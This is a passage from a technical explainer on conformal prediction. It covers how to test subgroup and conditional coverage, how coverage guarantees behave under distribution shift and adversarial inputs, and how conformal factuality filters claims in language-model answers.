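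The exact 95% interval, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson interval, contains every coverage rate that is compatible with the count. For 45 hits in 50 images, the lower end is 78.2%, the rate at which 45 or more hits would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper end is 96.7%, the rate at which 45 or fewer hits would have that probability. When 90% of the test cases are hits, the intervals are:

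| Test cases in the group | Hits | Exact 95% interval for coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 68.3% to 98.8% |
| 50 | 45 | 78.2% to 96.7% |
| 100 | 90 | 82.4% to 95.1% |
| 500 | 450 | 87.0% to 92.5% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88.0% to 91.8% |

A small test also leaves many real failures undetected. Suppose the hospital raises an alarm at 10 or more misses in 50 cases, which would happen 2.5% of the time in a group with exactly 90% coverage. The alarm would go off only 56% of the time if true coverage were 80%, and only 21% of the time if it were 85%. With 500 cases and the same false-alarm rate, the hospital would detect 85% coverage about 90% of the time.

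In the Alzheimer's audit, 33 of 40 visits by patients with a dementia rating above 4 were covered. Even if the visits were independent, the exact confidence interval for the coverage rate would run from 67% to 93%.

The interval describes coverage at the threshold the hospital has installed. A result clearly below 90% may reflect an unlucky calibration set rather than a fault in the method. Patients are affected in the same way whatever the cause, but the hospital would have to repeat the calibration with new data to find out whether the method is at fault.

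### Searching for the worst group

Now suppose the hospital tests 20 groups with 50 cases each and reports the lowest coverage. Even if every group has exactly 90% coverage, the lowest measured figure will typically be 82%, because some group will have been unlucky. The problem grows with the number of groups:

| Groups tested, 50 cases each | Typical lowest measured coverage | Chance that some group measures 80% or less |
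|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 86% | 12% |
| 20 | 82% | 39% |
| 100 | 78% | 92% |

These figures assume the groups do not overlap. Larger groups reduce the bias but do not remove it. With 500 cases in each of 20 groups, the lowest measured coverage is typically about 87.5%.

One correction widens each of the 20 intervals so that its error probability is at most 0.05/20, or 0.25%. The chance that any of them is wrong is then at most 5%, even if the groups overlap. For a group with 40 hits in 50, the ordinary interval runs from 66.3% to just under 90%, which suggests that coverage is below 90%. The corrected interval runs from 58.7% to 93.5%, so the result is compatible with 90% coverage.

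The correction makes real failures harder to detect. For a group of 50, the interval excludes 90% only if there are at least 13 misses, whereas 10 are enough when the hospital tests one group alone. If the group's true coverage is 80%, the chance of at least 13 misses is 19%, compared with 56% for at least 10.

Another correction is to split the test data. The hospital finds the group with the lowest coverage in one half and measures that group again in the other. With 25 cases per group in each half and true coverage of 90% everywhere, the lowest figure in the first half is typically 80%, but the second measurement averages 90%. The search cannot bias the second measurement because the two use different cases.

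Using half the test data to pick the group with the lowest coverage and the other half to measure that group's coverage gives an unbiased estimate, but the chosen group may not be the true worst one. Suppose one group has 80% coverage, the other 19 have 90%, and each half contains 25 points per group. The first half then picks out the 80% group only about 38% of the time. The estimate from the second half is also imprecise. If the prediction sets contain the true value for 22 of the 25 points, the exact 95% confidence interval for coverage runs from 69% to 97%.

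The hospital can avoid both corrections by naming one high-risk group before it looks at the results, as the Alzheimer's researchers did for each attribute. If it names several groups, it still needs the wider intervals.

### The average coverage gap

When there are no named groups, researchers often let an algorithm divide the inputs into clusters of similar cases. A common summary is the coverage gap, or CovGap. For G clusters with measured coverages C₁, …, C_G, it is

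CovGap = (1/G) · Σ |C_g − (1−α)|.

A weighted version multiplies each cluster's gap by the cluster's share of the test cases instead of by 1/G. Both versions treat overcoverage and undercoverage alike and average over clusters, so the result can be small even if one of many clusters has a very large gap.

Chance also inflates CovGap, because a random error in either direction counts as a gap. If every cluster has exactly 90% coverage, the expected CovGap is 3.3 percentage points with 50 test cases per cluster and 1.1 with 500.

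A more serious weakness is that the clusters may not match the groups with low coverage. Suppose coverage depends on a patient's age, but the algorithm clusters patients by 30 measurements, including age. Each cluster then contains patients of many ages, and its average coverage hides the low coverage of the oldest. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, found this effect in an experiment with only eight features.

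Grouping cases by the true answer can create the opposite error, where a test reports a failure even though pointwise coverage is perfect. For example, an interval that correctly contains the middle 90% of a normal distribution for every input has zero coverage among the most extreme answers, because those answers are by definition outside it.

### Worst-slab coverage

Maxime Cauchois, Suyash Gupta and John Duchi proposed a search over slices of the input space in 2021. A slab is the region between two parallel planes. For a direction v and two numbers a < b, it contains every input x with a ≤ v·x ≤ b, where v·x is a weighted sum of the features. Worst-slab coverage is

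WSC = minimum over v, a and b of the measured coverage in the slab,

subject to the slab containing at least a fraction δ of the test cases. Researchers often set δ to 10%. The search works as follows:

1. Draw a set of random directions, for example 1,000.
2. For each direction, compute v·x for every test case and sort the cases by this value.
3. Among all runs of consecutive cases that are long enough, find the one with the lowest coverage.
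4. Report the lowest figure over all the directions.

The minimum size keeps the search from picking out a few unlucky cases, but it also limits what the measure can detect. A region with 0.1% of inputs and zero coverage lowers the coverage of a slab that holds 10% of inputs by less than one percentage point.

Slabs are also limited in shape. If coverage is low for both very young and very old patients, a slab based on age can capture only one of these groups. Random directions seldom align exactly with the feature that matters. Braun and colleagues also note that the method is poorly suited to categorical features.

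Taking the minimum biases the coverage estimate severely downward here because the search covers so many slabs. With 1,500 test cases and slabs that must contain at least 10% of them, each direction has about 913,000 runs of consecutive cases, although most overlap heavily. Braun and colleagues simulated random hits and misses, independent of the input, and searched 1,000 slabs. The measured worst-slab coverage was below the true level, and it fell further as they added features.

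Theory limits the bias but does not give a usable correction. Braun and colleagues quote a result from the original proposal, by which worst-slab coverage for perfect sets falls below the target by no more than a constant times

√(min(d, log |V|) · log n / (δn)),

where d is the number of features, |V| the number of directions and n the number of test cases. With 1,500 cases, eight features and 1,000 directions, this expression is 58 percentage points before multiplying by the constant. Splitting the data is more practical. The engineer finds the worst slab in one half and measures its coverage in the other.

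Worst-slab coverage also ignores overcoverage, so a method can get a perfect result by returning every possible answer. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the largest gap between coverage and the target, in either direction, over slices with at least 10% of the test cases. With a 90% target, overcoverage cannot exceed 10 points, so this measure adds information only when the worst slice has more than 80% coverage.

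The same search bias affects this variant, because a search over finite test data would find some gap even for perfect intervals. Xu and co-workers found a gap above zero for intervals based on quantile regression even when calibration and test data came from the same distribution, and they attribute it to the method's approximation error.

### Predicting where the sets fail

Braun and colleagues treat this as a prediction problem. Let Z be 1 if the prediction set contains the true answer and 0 otherwise, and let p(x) be the pointwise coverage at input x. If p(x) is 90% at every input, the input doesn't help predict Z, and the best forecast is a constant 90%. So if a classifier reliably beats this constant on new data, coverage varies across inputs.

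They call their measure the excess risk of the target coverage, or ERT. The risk R of a forecast is its expected loss, for a loss function that is lowest on average when the forecast equals the true probability. The measure is

ERT = R(1−α) − R(p),

the amount by which the true coverage function beats the constant. Since p is unknown, a trained classifier h takes its place. No classifier can have a lower risk than p, so R(1−α) − R(h) is at most the true ERT.

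The choice of loss determines what the measure means. The version that Braun and colleagues recommend, L₁-ERT, equals the average distance between pointwise coverage and the target, which is the quantity that CovGap tries to estimate. With a 90% target, each test case contributes as follows:

| Classifier's forecast for the input | Set contains the truth | Set misses the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage above 90% | +0.1 | −0.9 |
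| Coverage below 90% | −0.1 | +0.9 |

In a region with 80% coverage, a classifier that correctly forecasts coverage below the 90% target gains an average of 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.1, which equals the shortfall of 10 percentage points. The classifier only has to predict correctly whether coverage is above or below the target, so this version needs less data than versions that require accurate probabilities.

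The classifier must not score the cases it learned from, or it could gain by memorizing chance misses. The procedure uses cross-validation:

1. Divide the test cases into five parts.
2. Train the classifier on four parts to predict Z from the input.
3. Compute the contributions of the cases in the remaining part.
4. Repeat until every case has had one turn, and average all the contributions.

If pointwise coverage holds, the expected contribution is zero whatever the classifier forecasts, but individual contributions still vary by chance. At 90% coverage, each has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the average over 1,500 cases has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. The claim that ERT gives a lower bound therefore applies to its expected value, and a single estimate can be slightly too high or even negative.

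Scoring forecasts above the target separately from those below it splits the measure into overcoverage and undercoverage. Braun and colleagues checked this on prediction sets that had 90% coverage at every input, using a target of 80%. As expected, overcoverage was about 10 points and undercoverage was about zero.

### How the measures compare

The main experiment used simulated data with eight features, of which only the first affected the noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 where that feature was zero and 2.5 at its extremes. Ordinary split conformal prediction gave every input an interval of the same width. With a large calibration set, its coverage would be nearly 100% in the middle and about 66% at the extremes. For comparison, the researchers used the true noise distribution to build ideal intervals with 90% coverage at every input. With 1,500 test cases, the results were:

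| Measure | Equal-width intervals | Ideal intervals | Correct value for ideal intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁-ERT | 9.1 points | −0.5 points | 0 |
| CovGap over clusters | 1.6 points | 1.4 points | 0 |
| Lowest coverage in any cluster | 86.8% | 88.1% | 90% |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74.0% | 79.0% | 90% |

The true average gap for the equal-width intervals was 9.8 points, so L₁-ERT recovered most of it. CovGap differed little between the two cases. Braun and colleagues set the number of clusters using the fourth root of the number of test cases, which suggests about six clusters of 250 test cases each. With clusters of that size, chance alone would produce a gap of about 1.5 points, close to both measured CovGap values.

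The worst-slab coverage estimate was nearly right for the equal-width intervals, which have about 72% coverage in the slab where the first feature lies between 0.8 and 1. That slab holds 10% of inputs. For the ideal intervals, the estimate was 79%, and a user who saw only that figure would wrongly conclude that these intervals failed badly too. This error persisted in tests with up to 50,000 cases.

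Braun and colleagues designed this experiment, in which seven of the eight features were irrelevant, to show the weakness of clusters. With a single feature, clusters estimated coverage reasonably well. They therefore also compared classifiers on eight public datasets, using intervals of equal width and averaging ten runs. They expressed each L₁-ERT estimate as a percentage of the highest estimate any classifier reached on that dataset at any test size. The best classifier, a neural network trained in advance on many tables of data, averaged 73%. LightGBM, a fast method that combines decision trees, averaged 69%, and clusters averaged 34%.

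The true gap is unknown for real data, so these percentages do not measure how much of it each classifier found. The highest of many estimates is also biased upwards, for the same reason that the lowest group coverage is biased downwards. The ranking is more informative, and it supports the recommendation to use LightGBM by default.

The two kinds of measure are useful together. On bank8FM, a benchmark dataset with eight features, equal-width intervals had a worst-slab coverage of 57% and an L₁-ERT of 9.8 points, which is clear evidence of failure. Intervals that scaled with an estimate of the local noise had a worst-slab coverage of 80% but an L₁-ERT of only 1.4 points. Perfect intervals had similar worst-slab coverage in the simulation, so the search for the worst slab may account for most of the shortfall.

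A low average gap can hide severe failures. Braun and colleagues compared two conformal scores on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of 100 kinds of object. The first score, based on each answer's own probability, had an L₁-ERT of 0.7 points, compared with 4.1 for the second, which adds up the probabilities of the most likely answers. Under a version of ERT that penalizes extreme errors more heavily, the first score did worse, with 0.41 against 0.19. They attribute this to empty prediction sets, which never contain the truth and which the first score produced more often. This version of ERT is more relevant for someone worried about the worst inputs, though it takes more data to estimate well.

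### Conformal Prediction Assessment

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, also train a classifier to predict hits and misses, but they use its output differently. They adjust the classifier's probabilities to match observed frequencies and treat the result, η(x), as an estimate of pointwise coverage. Their Conditional Validity Index is the average distance between these estimates and the target:

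CVI = average of |η(X) − (1−α)|.

Like ERT, the index splits into undercoverage and overcoverage. The framework also reports the share of inputs with low estimated coverage and their average shortfall. An undercoverage score of one point could mean that 10% of inputs fall short by 10 points or that 2% fall short by 50, and these figures distinguish the two cases. A curve of the estimates, sorted from lowest to highest, also distinguishes them, because a sharp drop at its left end indicates a small group with very low coverage.

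The index lacks ERT's protection against noise because its formula doesn't compare the classifier's estimates with new outcomes. If true coverage is 90% everywhere but the estimates are off by an average of 3 points, the index is 3 points, while ERT would be about zero or slightly negative. Zhou and colleagues prove the index approaches the true average gap as the data grow, but they assume the classifier's largest error at any input shrinks to zero, which a user with one dataset cannot verify.

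The framework is better suited to ranking conformal methods. The researchers simulated four kinds of data with 2,000 cases each, using half to build the intervals and half to assess them. They ranked nine ways of building intervals and compared their ranking with the true one. A rank correlation that gives more weight to large differences averaged between 0.78 and 0.90. The three methods ranked highest included 58% to 92% of the true top three. The 58% came from a setting where several methods performed almost equally, so ranking errors there mattered little.

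The ranking became much less accurate on non-linear data when the classifier was logistic regression, which can only draw a flat boundary between inputs. Zhou and colleagues recommend choosing among several more flexible classifiers and using at least about 800 cases for ordinary regression tasks.

On nine real datasets, the predicted coverage rates matched the observed ones closely, usually with an average error below one percentage point. This check is limited because a classifier that predicted 90% for every input would also pass it whenever average coverage was 90%, even if it had found none of the variation in coverage.

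An example with bicycle rentals gives more convincing evidence, because other data confirm where coverage was low. Equal-width intervals for hourly rentals had average coverage near 90%, but the classifier estimated low coverage during peak commuting hours. The observed hit rates by hour broadly matched this pattern. Two methods with intervals of varying width reduced the undercoverage, and the framework ranked both above the equal-width method.

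The framework retrains the chosen method on all the data, so the intervals in use are not exactly the ones the researchers assessed. The coverage estimates apply to the new intervals only if training on the larger dataset changes coverage little at each input. Zhou and colleagues prove that this holds for one common type of interval under further assumptions. A hospital that wants to assess a threshold already in use should keep it fixed and test it on new cases.

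### What a passed test means

By testing a list of named groups, the hospital can state a lower limit on coverage for every group on the list with 95% confidence. If each of 20 groups has 500 cases, and the prediction sets contain the true outcome in 90% of them, the confidence intervals extend about 4 percentage points on either side after correcting for the number of groups. The limits do not apply to smaller groups within those on the list.

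In a classifier-based test, a clearly positive ERT is evidence that coverage varies, whichever classifier produced it. A value near zero may mean that coverage is even, or that the classifier was too weak or had too little data. On the eight public datasets, tests using clusters often found almost no variation where tests using stronger classifiers found a lot.

Braun and colleagues tested how fine a pattern LightGBM could detect by making the noise three times as large in ten narrow strips of one feature. With 3,000 test cases, LightGBM followed the drops in coverage well. But the strips together held 20% of the inputs, or about 600 cases, so the test gives little evidence of how well LightGBM detects rare failures.

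Suppose instead that coverage is zero in one small region and the hospital has 1,500 test cases:

| Region's share of inputs | Expected test cases from it | Chance of no test case from it | Amount it adds to the average coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | Almost zero | 0.9 points |
| 0.1% | 1.5 | 22% | 0.09 points |
| 0.01% | 0.15 | 86% | 0.009 points |

The standard error of L₁-ERT at this size is about 0.8 points, so the last two regions would not visibly change it. One or two misses would also give a classifier almost nothing to learn from. A region that never occurs in the test data cannot affect any of these measures, which is how the earlier result that no sample can rule out a rare spike applies in practice.

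If an engineer can name the region, the hospital can collect test cases from it directly instead of sampling at random from all inputs. Fifty independent, representative cases from the region give the same binomial interval for its coverage whether the region contains 10% of inputs or one in a million.

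## Does a subgroup guarantee survive when inputs in use differ from the calibration data?

A subgroup guarantee still holds when groups become more or less common, provided the distribution of scores within each group stays the same. If every group has at least 90% coverage, average coverage is at least 90% for any mix of those groups. The guarantee can fail when the cases within a group change. Unlabelled data from the new setting is generally not enough to detect such a failure, so correcting it requires new labels or an assumption about what has stayed the same.

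### A change in the mix of groups

Suppose every input belongs to exactly one group. Let c_g be the coverage in group g, and w_g the group's share of the inputs in use.

1. Average coverage in use is the sum of w_g·c_g over the groups.
2. Every c_g is at least 1−α and the shares add up to one, so the sum is at least 1−α.

This proof does not depend on the groups' shares of the calibration data. Across all possible mixes of groups, average coverage is lowest when every input comes from the group with the lowest coverage, and it then equals that group's coverage.

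In the earlier forecasting example, errors were twice as large for 5% of inputs. If that group becomes more common and nothing else changes, average coverage is:

| Group's share of inputs in use | One threshold (1.72) | Separate thresholds (1.64 and 3.29) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 85% | 90% |
| 50% | 76% | 90% |
| 100% | 61% | 90% |

With separate thresholds, the intervals become wider on average as the group grows, but coverage stays at 90%.

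When a rare group becomes common, chance variation in its calibration sample has a larger effect on average coverage. If the group has 19 calibration examples and the target is 90%, its coverage has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points across calibration sets. This adds 0.3 points of uncertainty to average coverage when the group makes up 5% of inputs, and 3.3 points when it makes up half.

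The same proof applies to class-conditional calibration. If hazards at the railway crossing rise from 1% of images to 20% but look the same as before, the alarm still sounds for 90% of them. In *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit*, Habib and Shihab (2026) call a change in the mix of groups "group-prior shift". They point out that changing the model or its scores, by contrast, requires fresh calibration.

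### From groups to weights

Gibbs and colleagues extend this result to overlapping groups and gradual changes. They consider covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the probability of each answer for a given input does not. Let f(x) be a weight, never negative, that describes how much more or less common input x becomes. Coverage in use is then

(average of f(X) over the covered cases, counting misses as zero) / (average of f(X)),

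where both averages use the original distribution. Their method, which fits one threshold rule to a whole family of weights, makes this ratio at least 1−α for every non-negative f in the family. A weight of 1 inside a group and 0 outside describes a population drawn only from that group, so subgroup coverage is a special case.

The hospital that listed "everyone", "over 80" and "diabetic" is therefore protected against any shift in which a patient's weight is the sum of one number for everyone, a second if the patient is over 80 and a third if the patient is diabetic. For example, if diabetics become three times as common relative to other patients, coverage still averages exactly 90% under the new mix, although it varies between the four categories of patient.

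The family does not include a shift that affects only diabetics over 80, whose coverage is 84%. If they grow from 10% of patients to 50% and the other categories shrink in proportion, average coverage falls to 87.3%. Adding "over 80 and diabetic" to the list would prevent this drop.

The hospital does not need to know which shift in the family will occur, but if it knows the exact shift, it can use weighted conformal prediction, which weights each calibration score by f. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, gives the example of a subgroup that grows from 0.05% of the original population to about 1% of the new one. Each calibration example from the subgroup then counts about 21 times as much as one from outside it. A worst-case analysis would divide the size of the calibration set by 21, but Pournaderi proves that for a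 95% target the relevant factor is about 5, because the shift affects so few cases.

Weighting the calibration data restores only average coverage for the new population. The subgroup still makes up less than the 5% of cases that the guarantee allows to be missed, so its coverage could be zero. A calibration set of 10,000 would contain only about five members of the subgroup, too few to set a separate threshold for it.

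### Change inside a group

Now suppose the hard-to-predict group keeps its share of inputs, but the standard deviation of its errors rises from 2 to 3. Its threshold is still 3.29, so its coverage falls from 90% to 73%.

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi, ICML 2026) uses intensive-care records from the GOSSIS collection to separate distribution shift from the problem that group-wise calibration solves. Hospitals differ in which measurements they record, and a model may make larger errors for patients with a particular pattern of missing data. Ordinary split conformal prediction had 90% coverage on average but only 82% in a subgroup with little missing data.

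The researchers split a group's coverage gap into two parts:

- **Calibration heterogeneity (η)** is the largest difference between the cumulative score distribution of the group and that of all patients, both measured in the calibration population.
- **Within-group shift (δ)** is the largest difference between the group's own score distributions in the calibration population and in use.

With continuous scores and n independent calibration examples, m of them from the group, the group's expected coverage differs from the target by at most

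- η + δ + 1/(n+1) with one threshold;
- δ + 1/(m+1) with a separate threshold for the group.

Separate thresholds remove η but leave δ. In the forecasting example, δ is 19 percentage points and the actual shortfall is 17.

To narrow the gaps, the researchers chose the measurement whose rate of missing values varied most between hospitals. They calibrated one threshold for patients with that measurement and another for patients without it. On GOSSIS, this reduced the largest gap from 2.8–4.4 points to 1.5–2.1, depending on the model, and changed the average set size by less than 1%. On MIMIC-IV, which contains records from one hospital, the gap fell from 4.9–7.5 points to 2.6–4.6.

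The 82% figure is 8 points below the target, so it cannot be typical of the 2.8–4.4 point gaps. It may come from one split of the data or from a group other than the two that received their own thresholds.

### What the longer version adds

You, Ou and colleagues (2026) released a longer version under the same title in September, with somewhat different figures. They predicted whether patients would die in hospital, using 106,488 GOSSIS records from 82 hospitals. Different hospitals supplied the data for training, choosing the measurement, calibration and testing. In MIMIC-IV, the shift was between care units. The gap is the larger of the two groups' distances from 90% coverage, in percentage points, averaged over several divisions of the data:

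| Model | GOSSIS, one threshold → separate | MIMIC-IV, one threshold → separate |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4.0 → 2.1 | 8.3 → 5.2 |
| XGBoost | 2.9 → 2.6 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Neural network | 2.9 → 1.7 | 5.8 → 2.9 |

Chance probably accounts for part of the remaining gaps on GOSSIS, where the smallest calibration group had 783 patients and its coverage would vary by about 1 point from chance alone. Chance explains much less of the 5.2-point gap on MIMIC-IV, so within-group shift is the likelier cause there. For XGBoost on GOSSIS, the small improvement came from less overcoverage, and the largest shortfall did not change.

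In five of the six comparisons, separate thresholds for low, medium and high predicted risk gave smaller gaps than separate thresholds for patients with and without a missing measurement, even though the test groups were defined by missing data. However, the risk-based thresholds have no guarantee for those test groups.

The improvement also shrank when the researchers examined each GOSSIS hospital separately. It was 0.45 points for logistic regression and almost zero for the neural network. XGBoost became 0.23 points worse, though that change could be due to chance. In the pooled results, low coverage at one hospital had offset high coverage at another.

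A constructed example in the paper shows how a shift within a group can upset this cancellation. The group has 80% coverage at hospital A and 100% at hospital B, with equal numbers of patients at each, so its overall coverage is exactly 90%. If A's share of the group's patients rises to 80%, the group's coverage falls to 84%, although nothing has changed within either hospital. Treating each combination of group and hospital as its own subgroup would protect against this, but only for hospitals in the calibration data.

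The coverage guarantee for the chosen groups also did not extend to patients with each outcome. With XGBoost and separate thresholds on GOSSIS, coverage was 89.5% overall, but the prediction sets included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Calibrating by predicted risk and outcome together raised coverage among patients who died to 90.8%, but the prediction sets then contained both outcomes for 63.7% of all patients.

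### From photographs to sketches

Class-conditional thresholds can fail completely when the appearance of the classes changes. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) tested CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, vision-language models that classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. They calibrated on 25,000 ImageNet photographs, about 25 for each of 1,000 classes, and tested on ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 sketches per class.

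With one threshold and a 90% target, average coverage on the sketches was about 86% for all three models. But coverage was below 70% in 10–12% of classes and 0% in the worst class. Each class had 50 images, so if true coverage were 90% in every class, almost no classes would fall below 70% by chance.

On new photographs, separate thresholds raised the worst class's coverage from about 20% to 52–55%. On sketches they did not help. For CLIP, the results on sketches were:

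| Calibration | Labelled sketches needed | Average coverage | Worst class | Answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold from photographs | None | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Threshold per class from photographs | None | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Clustered thresholds from photographs | None | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Scores realigned using unlabelled sketches | None | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| Threshold per class from sketches | Every class | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

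The 75% in the last row does not mean that the repair failed, because the lowest of 1,000 measured rates is biased downwards.

The thresholds did not transfer because the difficult classes changed. The correlation between the thresholds learned from photographs and those needed for sketches was 0.09 to 0.20. Noise lowers this figure, since each photograph threshold was learned from about 25 images. However, a class's coverage on sketches also had little relation to its accuracy or coverage on photographs. Its correlation with accuracy on sketches was about 0.7. The engineer would need labelled sketches to find out which classes were at risk of low coverage.

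Calibrating each class on sketches requires many labels. With five or fewer labelled sketches per class, every threshold was infinite and the sets contained all 1,000 classes. With 15 per class, or 15,000 in total, the worst class still had only 50–55% coverage. When CLIP was calibrated on photographs with a stricter target of 99.9%, its sets contained 453 classes on average, yet the worst class had only 31% coverage.

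### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove that a better method alone could not remove this need for labels. For a fixed score, even full knowledge of the labelled calibration distribution and unlimited unlabelled inputs from the new setting do not determine the threshold that each class needs if answers there may depend on inputs in any way.

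To illustrate the proof with the railway camera, suppose 10% of the new images show fog and another 5% show hazards in clear weather. Suppose also that the model gives "hazard" a much lower probability in fog.

1. In one possible world, no foggy image shows a hazard. A low threshold is enough for 90% coverage of hazards.
2. In a second world, every foggy image shows a hazard. Two thirds of all hazards are then in fog, and the low threshold misses them.
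3. The unlabelled images are the same in both worlds, so a method without new labels must return the same sets in both.
4. To cover 90% of hazards in the second world, the method must include "hazard" for at least 85% of foggy images. In the first world, all of these are false alarms.

Without labels, a method can still guarantee coverage by returning every possible answer, but it cannot also guarantee small sets. This argument no longer applies if the engineer can justify an assumption that links the calibration data to the data in use. Han and colleagues give covariate shift and label shift as examples. Under label shift, class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not, so the thresholds originally calibrated for each class remain valid.

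Their experiments show that separate class thresholds set on the original calibration data sometimes help even without such a justification. The target was 90% coverage, and the measure was average coverage across the tenth of classes with the lowest coverage. When an action-recognition system was tested on new people, separate thresholds raised this average from 73.5% to 81.0%. When the system was tested on a different dataset and sensor, the average stayed near zero. For a classifier calibrated on sketches and tested on photographs, separate thresholds lowered the average from 86.9% to 78.0% and nearly tripled the size of the prediction sets. The calibration data alone did not indicate which result to expect.

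With labels from the new setting, an engineer can guarantee at least 90% coverage in every class at once, with 95% confidence. Under the rule that Han and colleagues use, finite thresholds require at least 42 labels per class for two classes, 74 for 60 classes and 101 for 1,000. The prediction sets are large when the number of labels is near these minimums. In the action-recognition task with 60 classes, 79 labels per class gave sets 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary class-conditional calibration on the same labels, which lacks the 95% guarantee. With 149 labels per class, they were 2.25 times as large.

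### Inputs chosen by an adversary

All these guarantees assume that inputs are not chosen according to whether the prediction set will contain the truth, but an adversary can choose inputs for which it won't. Suppose a baggage scanner has 90% coverage for the class "weapon". A smuggler who can test the scanner tries different ways of packing a weapon until the set omits "weapon", then packs every bag that way. Coverage for those bags is zero, even though the guarantee for their class is valid.

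The smuggler has changed the score distribution within the class. If no kind of case can become more than B times as common as it was in calibration, miscoverage is at most B times its original rate. With 90% coverage, doubling the frequency of the cases that the prediction sets miss can reduce coverage to 80%, and a tenfold increase can reduce it to zero. The smuggler can make one rare arrangement thousands of times as common, so even 99.9% coverage gives no protection.

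ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because they mislead image classifiers, is a mild example of this kind of selection. In Sharma and Dutta's tests, which had a 90% coverage target, average coverage on ImageNet-A was 82% for CLIP, 74% for SigLIP and 65% for OpenCLIP. Larger versions of the models did better, reaching up to 88%. The photographs weren't chosen to defeat the thresholds in these tests, so an attacker who could query the system might lower coverage much further.

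Adding known attacks to the calibration set protects against future attacks only if the future attacks come from the same distribution as the known ones. This condition may fail if, for example, an attacker can test the recalibrated baggage scanner and search for a new way to pack the bag.

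## What do coverage guarantees mean for language models?

Most questions put to a language model have many acceptable answers, so there is no single true answer for a prediction set to contain. Conformal methods for text instead guarantee one of two things. Some return a set of sampled answers that includes at least one acceptable answer at a stated rate. Others delete doubtful claims from an answer so that, at a stated rate, no false claim remains. Both rates are averages over prompts, so they can hold even when answers on rare topics fail. Thresholds that depend on the prompt reduce this problem. Both guarantees also depend on how accurately the grader judged the calibration answers, and an empty answer counts as a success under deletion methods.

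### Two meanings of coverage

A sampling method draws several answers from the model, and a verifier, usually a second model, scores each one, with higher scores being worse, as before. A calibration prompt's score is the lowest score among its correct answers, because any threshold at or above that score keeps at least one correct answer. The remaining steps are the same as in ordinary split conformal prediction.

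*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the deletion method. The paper treats a statement as representing the set of all statements that imply it. For example, the set for "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" includes "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". A statement is correct exactly when its set contains the full truth. Deleting a detail makes the answer vaguer and the set larger, so a vaguer answer corresponds to a larger prediction set.

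| | Sampled set | Answer with claims deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Success | At least one answer in the set is acceptable | No false claim remains |
| Price of higher coverage | More answers to choose from | Less text |
| Empty result | Counts as a miss | Counts as a success |

A classifier can always reach 100% coverage by returning every class, but a method that samples answers from a language model cannot always do so. If 12% of prompts have no correct answer among the samples, coverage is at most 88%, even when the method keeps every sample.

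### Deleting claims, step by step

The deletion method is called conformal factuality. It works as follows:

1. Use a language model to split each answer into separate claims.
2. Give each claim a confidence. One measure samples five more answers to the same prompt and counts how many of them contain the claim.
3. For each of n calibration prompts, have a grader mark every claim true or false. The prompt's score is the highest confidence of any false claim, or the lowest possible value if every claim is true.
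4. Take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold.
5. For a new prompt, delete every claim whose confidence is at or below the threshold, and merge the rest into a text.

Suppose a model writes a short biography of a chemist that contains five claims:

| Claim | Confidence | True? | Kept at a threshold of 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was a chemist | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| She worked in Vienna | 0.85 | Yes | Yes |
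| She was born in 1902 | 0.70 | Yes | No |
| She won a national prize | 0.60 | No | No |
| She wrote three textbooks | 0.40 | No | No |

If this were a calibration prompt, its score would be 0.60. If it were a new prompt and the threshold were 0.75, the filter would return two true claims and delete both false claims and the true birth year. If the model had been 80% confident in the false claim about the prize, the filter would have kept it and the whole answer would count as a miss.

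The filtered answer contains no false claims exactly when the prompt's score is at or below the threshold, so the earlier proof for average coverage applies directly.

### How much text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets, and labelled the claims themselves. They split each dataset in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. On average, the share of answers without a false claim matched the target, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across splits. Chance explains a spread of this size, because with 25 prompts in each half, the Beta law and test noise together predict a standard deviation of about 7 points at a 90% target and 11 points at an 80% target.

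The price depended on the task:

- For biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to 80% when the filter deleted about half of the claims.
- For questions that people had typed into Google, it rose by about 15 points when the filter deleted a quarter.
- For maths problems, it also rose by about 15 points, but the filter deleted only a tenth.

Deleting claims can make an answer misleading even when every remaining claim is true. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name and noted that it was unclear which one the user meant. The filtered answer described only the blues guitarist. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) notes that the original method counts an answer as factual if each claim, taken separately, follows from the truth. The filter could therefore delete a step in a mathematical argument and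 keep a true conclusion that depends on that step.

### Rare topics

If 1.5% of prompts ask about obscure people, average coverage can stay at 90% even when every filtered answer about them contains a false claim, because the earlier limit α/π exceeds 1.

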